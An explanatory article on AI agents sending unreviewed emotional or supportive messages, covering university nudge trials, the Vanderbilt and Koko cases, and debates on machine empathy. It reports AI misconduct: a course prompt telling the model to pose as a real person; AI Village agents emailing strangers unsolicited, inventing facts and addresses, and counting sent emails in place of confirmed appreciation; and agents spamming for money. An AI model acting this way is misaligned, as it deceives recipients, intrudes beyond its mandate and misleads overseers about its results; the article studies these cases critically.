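# Emotional Support Messages Sent by AI Agents Without Human Review

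## What are emotional messages sent by AI without human review?

An emotional message sent by AI without human review is one that software writes and sends to a particular person to encourage them, comfort them or show concern, rather than only to inform them. Nobody else reads the message before it goes out or has the chance to change or stop it. The sender is usually an AI agent, a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as sending a message, without step-by-step instruction.

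Universities, training companies and chatbot makers all run systems that nearly fit this description, but few studies test this exact practice. Most of the relevant evidence is about reminders with fixed wording, chatbot conversations that the user started, and messages that a person approved.

### An example from an online course

*Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (Wang, Fu et al., 2025) describes a working example from an introductory AI course at a Chinese university. Students in the course type to an AI teacher, AI assistants and AI classmates in place of a lecturer. Of the 186 students in the first run, 76 did not finish, so the team built a system to identify students who were disengaging and write to them.

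The course logs what each student types, and a model uses the log to predict whether the student will drop out. With enough past records to train on, the best version classified 95.4% of test cases correctly. A new course has no such records, so the system has to rely on a general model. GPT-4, given no examples, identified only a quarter of the dropout cases.

After the system flags a student, a language model receives the student's username, days since last login, past exchanges with the characters, and current and next chapters. Its instructions are to write an email in the voice of one character, such as "Curious Baby", using this material to catch the student's interest and entice them back. The email is then sent, and the paper describes no step where a person approves each one, though the team writes that it monitors AI outputs and corrects inaccuracies.

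The instructions also contain the line "make sure that you are a real person writing the email". Probably few students were fooled, since the emails carry the name of an AI character and participants had agreed to a study that used AI-generated content. The emails' purpose is also mixed. The team took its idea from the notifications of Duolingo, a language-learning app, and Character.AI, a companion app (a chatbot designed for friendship, romance or emotional company), and the instructions list user retention as a goal. The friendly tone is meant to bring students back to the platform, which they can do without feeling any better.

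### Four features that vary independently

Either the student or the system can start the exchange. *Three ways AI can support student success and well-being* (Walsh, 2023) describes Cara, a University of Galway assistant that responds when students ask about fees, registration or support, and can pass them to staff. An initiated message is one the system sends first. Some systems send these on a schedule. The University of Wisconsin-Green Bay's bot asks students every seven to ten days how they are feeling, and students can opt out, according to WisBusiness' *UW-Green Bay*. Northern Illinois University (NIU) also sends regular text check-ins on topics that include emotional wellbeing and belonging. Other systems send a message after an event in the student's records. Colaberry (2025), a training company, describes an "AI mentor" that contacts students after five days without a login. The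 company reports more logins and a good rate of replies, but it sells the system and gives no comparison group, so its account is evidence that such a product exists, but not that the messages work.

Companion software may send messages without a practical reason. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the source code of twelve open-source projects and compares companions with task assistants built on the same machinery. The assistants' messages had to be useful, but Miru, a companion app, treats a long silence as grounds for a light greeting.

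**The text can be fixed or generated.** The University of Staffordshire's *Beacon app to form part of trial on student wellbeing* (2024) describes an app whose push notifications point students to wellbeing and careers support. These are nudges, short prompts meant to change behaviour without compulsion, and they form one of the three university schemes in TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026), a synthesis of randomised trials. Colaberry's mentor combines the two approaches. It opens with a template, filled in with the student's name and recent activity, and an AI then conducts the rest of the conversation. The difference matters for safety because somebody has read a fixed text at least once and every recipient gets the same words, while a generated text is new each time and can be bad even if thousands of others are good.

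**What personal data shape it.** Beacon reacts to learning analytics, the use of attendance, login and similar records to estimate which students are struggling. A system can also ask students directly. Northumbria University compared analytics with a wellbeing questionnaire as ways of choosing whom to nudge, according to TASO. The Chinese course drew on the text of old conversations. Some companions also store the model's own conclusions. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA, an assistant, accepts only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, while Miru keeps impressions that the model has formed. The recipient can check a message like "You haven't logged in this week", but a message based on a guess about their mood, which they have never seen or confirmed, can be badly misjudged.

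**Whether a person reads it before sending.** In a common university arrangement, a model estimates each student's risk of failing or withdrawing and the estimate reaches support teams and teachers through dashboards and alerts, as *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) explains. A member of staff can then decide whether to write, and what. The companion add-on dylan-heartbeat is the opposite extreme. It wakes its model after a period of silence, and unless the model outputs an explicit marker for "no action", whatever it has written goes to the user's phone. Other programs have automatic brakes. Sentient, an assistant, holds notifications during quiet hours, and the companion N.E.K.O stops making contact after the user says goodbye. Those brakes govern timing. They do not read the message for sense or kindness, so they are no substitute for human review, which itself comes in several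 degrees. (Feng and colleagues inspected the code without running it, so their findings concern what the programs are built to do.)

Messages with fixed text are hard to classify as reviewed or unreviewed, because staff may have approved every word but had no part in deciding who gets them. For example, a cheerful reminder about careers advice could reach a student who stopped logging in because of a death in the family.

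| System | Who starts | Text | Personal data | What a person reads before sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon (university nudge app) | System | Fixed | Engagement records | The standard wording |
| Cara (student assistant) | Student | Answers from a base that staff update | The student's question | The stored answers, not each reply |
| Colaberry's AI mentor | System | Template, then generated | Name, logins, progress | The template at most |
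| Chinese course's email agent | System | Generated | Days offline, past chats, chapter | No approval step described |
| dylan-heartbeat (companion add-on) | System | Generated | At least the length of the silence | Nothing |
| General-purpose chatbot, ordinary use | User | Generated | The conversation, sometimes saved memories | Nothing |

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have mostly sent messages only in reply to users, but this is changing. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Introduces Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026) describes agents that run on their own cloud computers and continue assignments while the user is away. OpenAI presents them as a tool for work, but Feng and colleagues found that companions and assistants share the same mechanisms for waking up and contacting users. An agent that reports on a finished task would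 therefore need little new engineering to ask how the user is.

Separating these features also helps separate three objections to a message: that a machine wrote it, that nobody checked it, and that the recipient did not ask for it. A worried student who messages a chatbot has asked for the reply, so only the first two objections apply. The first and third apply to an unprompted email that a tutor drafted with AI and then corrected. The second and third apply to a Beacon notification, because a human wrote the wording but nobody checked that it suits the student, who did not ask for it.

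### How many students already turn to AI

Many students seek this kind of support unprompted. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) summarises a survey of 2,020 Bath students, published that November in *JMIR Mental Health*. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports that 25.1% had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. Among students with very low wellbeing, the share was more than a third. Some students asked AI what to do when they felt distressed, some wanted to understand their own mental health, and some treated it as a therapist or coach.

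Those 2,020 students were 9.1% of the roughly 22,000 the university invited. In a random sample of this size, chance alone would move the figure by only about two percentage points in either direction. The larger uncertainty comes from the nine in ten who did not answer. Students interested in AI or mental health may have been more likely to reply, which would inflate the figure, while students too unwell to deal with email would be missing from it. If none of the non-respondents had ever used AI this way, the true share would be a little over 2%. This need not be true, but the survey cannot rule it out. The survey also covers only one university.

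Other surveys give different numbers because their respondents and questions differ. Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 33% of UK students and recent graduates in the Cibyl Student Mental Health Study use an AI tool to help manage their mental health. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* puts the share at 18% of surveyed American college students. Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) puts it at nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England. It seems fair to say that a substantial minority of university students use AI for mental health support. These surveys measure how many people turn to AI, so they do not show how many would welcome an unsolicited message.

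### How studies measure whether messages help

Wellbeing, meaning how well a person feels and functions, is usually measured with a short questionnaire such as the WHO-5. The official version (WHO, 2024) has five statements, including "I have felt calm and relaxed". The respondent rates how often each was true over the last two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The ratings are added up and multiplied by four to give a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better wellbeing. For example, ratings of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 3 add up to 12, which gives a score of 48. A score below 50 suggests that the person has poor wellbeing and may need further assessment, but it is not a diagnosis.

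Depression and loneliness have their own scales. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, with a total score from 0 to 27. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how often people feel, for example, left out or without companionship. The full version has twenty items, and a common short version has three. Higher scores are worse on both scales. The scales measure different things, and a message could leave someone calmer that evening but just as lonely a month later.

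An average score can also change because different people answered. Cibyl reported that students' mean WHO-5 score rose from 50.9 to 56.5 in a year. Wonkhe points out that over the same year, graduates rose from 6% to 20% of the sample and full-time students fell from 86% to 64%. Cibyl also reported a fall in low mental health. Wonkhe's check suggests that the extra graduates do not explain this fall, but the published figures do not allow the same check for age or mode of study.

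A randomised controlled trial addresses this problem by choosing at random who gets the message. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways researchers did not measure, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce is evidence that the message had an effect. Researchers normally count everyone in their assigned group, including people who never opened the message, because leaving those people out would mean comparing willing readers with everybody else.

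What the comparison group receives matters just as much. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) reports a five-week trial on saving electricity and hot water with 233 university residents in Beijing. The trial compared nudges written by a language model with two conventional kinds of feedback. A comparison like this shows what AI-written personalisation adds to an ordinary nudge, but not how a nudge compares with no message.

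The Chinese course had no comparison group of similar students who got nothing or got a plain reminder. Students logged in 14 times in the three days up to the mailing and 25 times in the three days after it. Of the 17 students who logged in after the mailing, eight had received an email, and those eight had been away for 52.6 days on average. The email quite likely brought some of them back, but the paper does not report how many students received one. The eight had sent an average of 0.25 messages each before the mailing, or two in total, so at most two had any past chat for the email to recall, and the AI's memory of conversations cannot explain why the others returned.

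Trials report their results on different scales, so researchers often convert them to an effect size, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average):

$$d = \frac{\text{mean with messages} - \text{mean without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the group that received messages ends up 4 points higher. The effect size is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. One person would gain 4 points by moving a single answer up one step. A randomly chosen person from the message group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. A simple two-group trial needs nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting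 an effect this small. A trial with 50 people in each group could therefore find "no significant difference" even if the messages had a small benefit or caused a small harm.

Surveys that find AI use and loneliness together cannot show that one causes the other. In the Cibyl study, AI use was highest among students with low mental health, no friends or poor friendships, and Mass General Brigham's researchers found more use among students with more severe symptoms. Chatbots may crowd out friends, or students without friends may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to at night. Moving to a new city could also separately cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Following the same students for a year helps establish which came first, but a student may still start using a chatbot in October because she already expects to feel worse that winter.

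## What are the arguments for and against sending them?

An AI agent that writes first can reach students who neither book a counselling appointment nor open a chatbot. Supporters of unreviewed messages base much of their case on this. Critics doubt that these students want the messages, or that they would value them much once they knew a machine had written them.

### The case for sending

One argument for sending these messages is that more people need support than staff can write to, software can write to all of them at almost no extra cost, and a kind message is better than silence. British universities seem to have more students in need of support than they can help. Kieran Phelan, a senior tutor at the University of Nottingham, writes in HEPI's *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026) that demand often outpaces efforts to add capacity, and that mental health advisers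 consider over half of their caseload high risk.

It is less certain whether a kind message is better than silence. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* describes American polling in which nearly 60% of adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional. Some of them may have had no professional to go to, since uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to report using AI tools. Others may have used the chatbot instead of making an appointment. If messages that point students to counselling work, they also lengthen the queue, and a student who finally asks for help and then waits six weeks may feel worse than before. A randomised trial could test whether the messages help by comparing how many students in each group see a counsellor and how they are doing by the end of term.

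Software can also work at night and help people get faster replies. When volunteers at Koko, an online peer-support service, could send replies drafted by a language model, response times fell by half, to well under a minute, according to co-founder Rob Morris's Twitter thread *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. But those recipients had just asked for help, so a quick answer was bound to be timely. An agent that writes first has to guess when to do so, and a check-in at 2 a.m. may start a conversation that no staff member can join until 9 a.m. Sending the same message at random hours would show how much timing matters.

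Some people would rather confide in a machine. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people disclosed more to virtual agents because they worried less about judgement, and another study in which confiding in a chatbot felt as good as confiding in a person. A participant in *Cautious optimism* (2025), a study of public views on medical AI, wanted to keep certain things from human doctors for fear of judgement. But this evidence is about what people tell a machine, and a message the agent initiates arrives before the student has told it anything. She may conclude that the university has already judged her to be struggling. The advantage also shrinks if a tutor can read her reply, so human review may make students less candid. A university could test this by letting staff read the replies of one group of students but not another, telling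 each group which applies, and comparing what they disclose.

Review also causes delay. At two minutes each, 5,000 check-ins would take more than 160 hours to read, so requiring someone to read every message may mean that most are never sent. Suppose the messages slightly cheer 100 students in every 1,000 and badly upset one. Sending them is better than sending nothing if the hundred small benefits together outweigh the harm to that one student. Many people would reject this calculation because they believe no number of slightly better evenings makes up for a message that pushes someone towards self-harm.

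Even someone who accepts the calculation could avoid silence by having staff approve one fixed text for software to send to everyone at once, as the Beacon app does. The argument from delay therefore supports automatic sending, but it supports unreviewed AI writing only if the AI's text helps more than the approved text would. A trial could test this by giving one group no message, another the fixed text and a third the generated text.

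### Two messages that people approved

On 16 February 2023, the equity, diversity and inclusion office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its community about a mass shooting at Michigan State University that killed three students and injured five other people. Most of the email was about keeping the campus "safe and inclusive". A line in small type above the signatures described the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting*. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) noted that the email named Peabody once, used no other Vanderbilt-specific terms and referred to "shootings" when there had been one.

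Students were angry. Bethanie Stauffer, a 2022 graduate, said there was a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write a message about togetherness because the senders couldn't be bothered to reflect on it themselves. (CBS News credits this remark to a student, Laith Kayat, but the Hustler later corrected the attribution.) Joseph Sexton, a final-year student, said it felt wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel".

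Associate dean Nicole Joseph, who had signed the email with an assistant dean and a graduate assistant, apologised the next day. Both deans stepped back from their posts while the college investigated, and The Vanderbilt Hustler reported their return on 11 April. Camilla Benbow, the head of the college, said that the email had not gone through the usual layers of review and that senior administrators had not known about it. The chancellor added that staff had instructions not to write community messages with AI.

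A senior reader might well have stopped the email. Editing probably wouldn't have fixed it, because students like Sexton objected to any use of ChatGPT for this purpose. Some of the anger had other causes. Another student, Jackson Davis, thought the email was typical of the bland statements that university administrators put out whenever something terrible happens.

Koko ran the experiment in October 2022 and was criticized for it in January 2023, when Morris described it on Twitter. According to Edwards in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, a person using Koko wrote a few sentences about a problem, and the service passed them anonymously to another user, who wrote back. During the test, the helper could ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for a draft, then edit, send or reject it. About 4,000 people received some 30,000 messages produced this way, each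 with a note that the helper had written it "in collaboration with Koko Bot".

According to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), Morris reported that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than ones people wrote alone, but he told NBC News that he had no official data to share. He also wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them. This became the experiment's best-known result, but it probably wasn't a finding about users. Morris later said in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that by "people" he meant himself and his team, who had come to find the messages sterile, and that users had known about the bot from the start.

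Critics doubted that Koko's users had known enough. The note did not explain what the bot had done, and the only way to opt out was to leave the message unread. Koko's welcome page promised "real people who truly get you". Much of the anger came from onlookers on Twitter and was largely about experimenting on vulnerable people without proper consent, so it is weaker evidence about machine authorship than the Vanderbilt case. Koko's users provided better evidence later, when the service offered AI help as an option and most of them opted out, according to National Geographic.

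In both cases a person could have changed or stopped the message, but people still objected to the machine's part in it. Human review can catch a wrong fact or a cruel sentence, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who wanted another person to have thought about them.

### Can a machine's concern be worth having?

The psychologist Anat Perry told an audience in January 2026 that the Koko episode first interested her in how people respond to AI, according to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026). Psychologists commonly divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and wanting to help. Perry accepts that AI can understand what someone feels. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), she tries to explain why people like an AI's sympathetic reply but lose interest when they learn its source. She argues that this is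 partly because a machine doesn't share anyone's pain or joy, and partly because people have limited time and effort to give, so receiving their empathy shows someone that they matter. A language model can write to thousands of students without those limits.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) argues that Perry gives too much weight to the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child believes in it. The example is awkward because the parent really does care, and Perry's complaint is that the machine does not. The paper's argument that attitudes change is more convincing. In an experiment it cites, people found an AI more empathetic after researchers led them to believe that it had caring motives.

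They also doubt that empathy has to be scarce to be valued. They point to a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group, and argue that nobody would value such a hug less. That may be true, but the person giving the hug still chose to spend time on a particular person. Tagesson and Stenseke suggest that a future AI could do something similar if it attached itself to one person and treated them as more important than anyone else. Companion apps may move in that direction, but a university system that writes to everybody could not honestly claim to put each recipient first.

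Perry also told her audience that unexpected kindness from a colleague or neighbour is a sign of how they may treat you later. At a university, a tutor's note is a sign that the tutor might help next time. An automated note gives students no reason to expect later help unless the university adds a real promise, such as a call from a named adviser on Thursday.

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, go further than Perry and argue that empathic AI in medicine is impossible, immoral or both. They cite studies which found that patients tell doctors more, follow treatment more faithfully and cope better with bad news when they sense that the doctor is emotionally attuned to them in the moment. They define empathy as imagining how a particular situation feels to a particular person, guided by one's own emotional response. A computer, they argue,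 cannot empathise because it can only represent the situation and draw inferences from it. They consider its imitation of empathy the opposite of empathy, because it sets off the patient's response to being cared for when nobody is there to care.

They reject the objection that a good enough imitation would suffice, arguing that a system with no intention to help can help only by accident. That seems too strong, since an antibiotic has no intentions either and its effects are not accidental. Their clinical evidence is also about what patients sensed in their doctors, so it doesn't show whether a convincing imitation would bring the same benefits. Neither point refutes their moral claim, because if it is wrong to comfort someone by giving them a false impression, it is still wrong when the comfort works.

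Inzlicht and colleagues ask how AI's expressions of empathy affect the recipient, leaving aside whether AI can have empathy. In their own informal tests, ChatGPT kept expressing sympathy without tiring and did not favour one group over another, as people tend to. They compare talking to a chatbot with watching a television drama, which can move people who know that the characters are fictional. They also warn that people who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends disappointing, and that people who let AI express concern on their behalf may become worse at expressing it themselves. In a later essay, *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron call themselves cautious optimists.

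The two sides mostly agree about deception. Inzlicht and colleagues say that using empathic AI without telling people is dishonest and manipulative. The two sides disagree about how much a message still comforts the recipient once they know it came from an AI. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that, across nine studies with over 6,000 participants, people valued the same words more when they thought a human had written them. Messages that people value less can still be worth receiving, however.

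Whether an agent should send a message without review also depends on the kind of message. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) separates care assistants, which mainly have to be useful, from therapy and long-term treatment, where patients need to feel that someone truly cares about them. Among university messages, a notice that the counselling office is open until six only has to be correct, but a condolence hardly counts as one if nobody is sorry. Wording matters for the same reason. "I know how hard this is for you" is untrue when a language model writes it, however well it is phrased. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) makes this point about chatbots that claim to share a feeling. A message such as "You have missed three seminars, and here is who to call" avoids this problem because it doesn't claim any feeling.

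Telling people that an AI wrote to them may not be enough if they don't notice or understand. The Chinese course described earlier signed its emails with the name of an AI character but instructed the model to be a real person. An institution can check whether its label worked by asking recipients afterwards who they think wrote to them and seeing whether many name their tutor.

*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) found concerns about a lack of humanity, or related concerns about empathy, in 29 of 101 articles. But the review also notes that health professionals vary in how well they provide this human element. A fair comparison would be between the AI's message and the one an overworked staff member would have written that week, if they would have written one at all.

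### Messages nobody asked for

AI Village is a public experiment run by Sage, a non-profit. It gives AI agents computers, email accounts and broad goals, and lets them work almost entirely on their own. On 22 December 2025 the operators told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

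The agents tracked whether their thank-you emails were sent, which was easier to check. After sending one, they looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and confirmed that the Sent folder held one more email. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, reports that by Christmas Day they had recorded 157 acts and one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business. It reports hundreds of emails in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the page's summary, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes.

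One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the records of a software project, wrote six paragraphs of praise and sent them on Christmas morning. The email carried the model's name and a notice that the sender was an AI system. Pike published the email with a reply in which he wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

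Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness, and to confirm that it had.

Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not worked out what to do about it. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but people had reacted worse than the team expected. The operators added an instruction to the agents' prompt forbidding unsolicited email, and later that day also banned comments and code contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Willison at first thought that closing the email accounts would be safer than an instruction, but then realised that agents with free use of a computer could open new ones elsewhere. Binksmith continued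 to defend the project, and Hawking quotes him in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* on the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals. The agents later wrote a guide to kindness by consent and built a form where people could ask for help.

Nobody had hidden the sender, so deception does not explain the complaints. Pike was angry partly about the AI industry, including its spending and its effect on the planet, and a different recipient might have smiled and deleted the email. But Willison's objection doesn't depend on Pike's reaction. He thinks a person should make the decision to take up a stranger's time. Someone who wants to thank forty strangers has to give up an afternoon to do it, which is why few people try. An agent has no such reason to hold back, but each recipient still has to read the message.

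By September 2026, other agents were writing to strangers for money. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes iLands, where people set up agents that look for paid work online. Jeff Sebo, an academic who studies AI consciousness, counted about 40 emails from them in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money in some way. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Schneier (2026) published two more unsolicited emails from agents. None of these were supportive messages, but supportive ones could pile up in the same way. A student might hear from her university, her course platform and a wellbeing app on the same bad evening, without any coordination between them. iLands' founder apologised to Sebo and added an unsubscribe link, but recipients can use it only after the first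 email has interrupted them.

Universities can reply that they already have a relationship with their students, who gave them their addresses and expect to hear from them. A tutor who noticed that a student had stopped showing up and said nothing would seem negligent. This argument is stronger for messages about missed classes than for messages about mood, because students who signed up for timetables and fee reminders did not obviously agree to be contacted about their mood. The simplest way to test whether students want such messages is to ask them at enrolment and then see how many opt out after the first one. The answers of students with low wellbeing deserve separate attention, since these messages could help or harm them the most.

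A personal message also shows its recipient that she is being monitored. A student who reads "You haven't logged in for five days" learns that the platform tracks her logins. She may feel looked after, or she may start logging in every fourth day to avoid the messages, which would waste her time and make the login data misleading. Defenders can say that the university held the records anyway and that a message at least makes the monitoring visible. That is true, but it is also a reason to explain the monitoring before the first message arrives. A survey could establish whether students feel watched or looked after, preferably alongside login records that show whether they have started logging in just to avoid messages.

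### Mistakes, responsibility and staff

A mistake in an agent's instructions can affect everyone it writes to, while a tutor's clumsy email upsets one student. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a system that writes to 20,000 students every week sends about 20 harmful messages each time.

A month before the Pike email, AI Village had shown how bad the error rate could be. Shoshannah Tekofsky's post "What Do We Tell the Humans?" on AI Digest's *Village blog*, which Willison quotes, describes an earlier campaign. In two weeks, the project's Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails probably reached nobody. Willison thought this discussion of errors missed the point. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes and that the fault lay in letting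 them email real people without human review.

Corrections to an agent spread as fast as its mistakes. One change to the prompt appears to have stopped AI Village's thank-you campaign in a day, and no university could change the habits of 500 tutors that quickly. But someone has to notice the problem first. AI Village's operators heard about it from famous programmers, while a distressed first-year student may delete the message without telling anyone. To judge the risk, a university could mix a sample of the agent's messages with a sample written by staff, and ask readers who don't know which is which to mark the harmful ones.

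It can also be unclear who is responsible. iLands' founder told Sebo that no person or instruction from the platform had prompted the emails he received. AI Village's emails carried the name Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which makes the model but was not involved in the experiment. At Vanderbilt, by contrast, students knew whom to be angry with because three people had signed the message. One of them apologised, and two stepped back from their jobs for almost two months.

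A university can take responsibility for a system's messages without anyone signing or reading each one, much as it does for automatic fee reminders. *Why care resists coding* (2026), an essay on medical AI, treats AI that supports clinicians as potentially acceptable where they remain answerable for what they tell patients, and aims most of its criticism at AI that takes over part of the relationship. That distinction would also be useful for unreviewed messages. Suppose a student writes back to say that a message was hurtful. Someone is answerable if a named person replies, can explain why she received it and can stop the next one, but nobody is if her reply goes to the same agent.

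The last objection is that if an institution can send 20,000 kind messages for very little money, it may decide it needs fewer people. Inzlicht and colleagues favour empathic AI but list the threat to caring jobs among its drawbacks. Sexton read the Vanderbilt email as a sign that the administration saw students more as customers than as a community. Phelan says universities should respond to students turning to AI by rediscovering how to be human.

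Supporters can say that nobody was writing these messages before, so there is no job to replace, and that automation could free counsellors for the students who need them most. Morris came to think that AI's best near-term use in mental health was paperwork such as billing, which would give therapists more time with clients. Whether counsellors gain time or lose their jobs depends on what a university does with its budget. Researchers could find out by comparing counselling posts and waiting times at universities that adopt such systems with those at similar universities that do not.

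## Do supportive messages sent by software improve wellbeing?

Researchers don't yet know whether supportive messages sent by software improve wellbeing. The largest trials of unrequested messages to students used wording that staff had written in advance, and they found no effect on attendance, logins or the use of support services. Too few students answered the wellbeing questions to show whether the messages helped them feel better. A trial of an AI wellbeing app found a modest improvement in students' mood, but it tested the whole app, including conversations that students started themselves. None of these trials isolated the effect of unrequested messages that a language model wrote and nobody checked.

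### Three trials at English universities

Universities that use learning analytics to decide which students to nudge assume that they can identify unhappy students by their low engagement with their course. They also assume that a link to the wellbeing service will help these students recover and re-engage. In autumn 2024, three English universities tested this idea in randomised trials for TASO, a charity that studies what works in higher education. All three sent nudges with fixed text.

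The University of East Anglia suspected that students weren't reading its usual email. TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of East Anglia)* (2026) describes how staff identified 1,213 undergraduates who had attended less than 60% of their classes by week five. About half received the usual email of about 700 words, and the rest received one of about 100 words. Both linked to support services and to a form where students could confirm they had seen the message. About 28% of the short-email group filled in the form, compared with 8% of the long-email group.

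Attendance over the rest of the term was almost identical, only 0.4 percentage points lower in the short-email group, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from 2.8 points lower to 1.9 points higher. Logins and on-time coursework didn't differ significantly either. A shorter email evidently gets more students to respond, but the trial can't establish whether either version was better than sending no email, because every student received one. The university interviewed only two students. One did not want to discuss their struggles with a stranger, and the other already knew about the wellbeing service and did not feel distressed.

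Northumbria University compared sending students an email with sending none. TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (Northumbria University, Newcastle)* (2026) reports that 13,122 of the university's 24,575 students agreed to take part, and that the university split them at random into three groups. It identified the 692 students in the first group who had scored below 50 on the WHO-5 at enrolment, and the 421 in the second whom its analytics system gave less than a 75% chance of continuing with their studies. These students received an email about either one-to-one counselling or SilverCloud, an online therapy programme. Everyone else in those two groups received a general email about wellbeing resources, and the third group received no email.

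The emails went out once, in October, and each began with an introduction from Ellen, the head of the wellbeing team. By December, the rate of self-referral to counselling or SilverCloud was 0.4 percentage points higher in the emailed groups than in the third group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The emails also had no significant effect on withdrawals. Students opened 17.7% of the emails and clicked a link in 2.1% of them, although nearly half of the students identified as at risk opened theirs.

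This result is weaker evidence against emailing than the trial's size suggests. The main analysis covered 6,001 students at higher risk, but fewer students than expected fell below the thresholds, so most people in the emailed groups received only the general message. TASO calculates that the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, far larger than a single email should be expected to have. The third group also had other contact from the university. Its student success team already sent course-support messages to students with low analytics scores, and a separate campaign phoned every first-year student to ask how they were doing.

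Northumbria's figures also show that engagement data can be a poor way to identify unhappy students. Across all three groups, 2,086 students reported low wellbeing, and the analytics system flagged only 261 of them, or one in eight. It flagged about one in eleven of the students who did not report low wellbeing. If its flags had been unrelated to wellbeing, it would still have flagged about 200 of the 2,086 by chance. An AI agent that relied on this system to choose whom to comfort would have missed seven in eight of the students who had said they felt low. Some of the mismatch may be due to timing, since students answered the questionnaire between four and twelve weeks before the emails went out and may have felt different by then.

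The students who reported low wellbeing also showed more interest in help. Among those who received the counselling email, 8.9% of the students chosen by questionnaire clicked a link, compared with 1.9% of those chosen by analytics. A university that wants to reach unhappy students would probably do better to ask them how they feel than to infer it from their logins.

TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of Staffordshire)* (2026) covers a trial of notifications sent through the university's Beacon app. Half of the 2,277 first-year students in the trial could receive up to three notifications during the term if their attendance over two weeks fell below 60%. 660 students fell below that threshold, 327 of them in the notification group. The notifications had no significant effect on attendance, logins or appointments with support services. Because of a data-handling error, 158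 students did not get a notification when they should have, which would have made any benefit harder to see.

One worrying result was that, among the 660, students in the notification group were five percentage points more likely to move on to "tiered support", which the university starts when attendance falls below 10% and logins stop. The notifications may have discouraged some students. Chance is a more likely explanation, because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and the difference was small and not significant across all 2,277 students. A second trial should still check for this effect, since an institution that looks only for benefits could easily miss a harm of this size.

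The nine students interviewed at Staffordshire generally liked the tone of the notifications, and one said the notifications made them want to attend more. Staff remembered one student who was angry and asked why the university was watching them. Some students found the app's display of their engagement data confusing.

| University | Comparison | Students in main analysis | Main result | Replies to later wellbeing survey |
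|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Anglia | Short email or long email | 1,213 | Attendance 0.4 points lower with the short email, not significant | 29 |
| Northumbria | One email or none | 6,001 | Self-referrals 0.4 points higher with an email, not significant | Wellbeing not an outcome |
| Staffordshire | Up to three app notifications or none | 660 | Attendance 1.8 points higher with notifications, not significant | 93 |

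These trials did not establish whether the messages affected wellbeing. Northumbria used the WHO-5 to choose recipients but did not test whether their scores improved afterwards. At Staffordshire, fewer than ten of the 93 students who answered the wellbeing survey had received a notification. Getting enough recipients to respond will be hard in any similar trial, because students who have stopped attending classes are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about how they feel.

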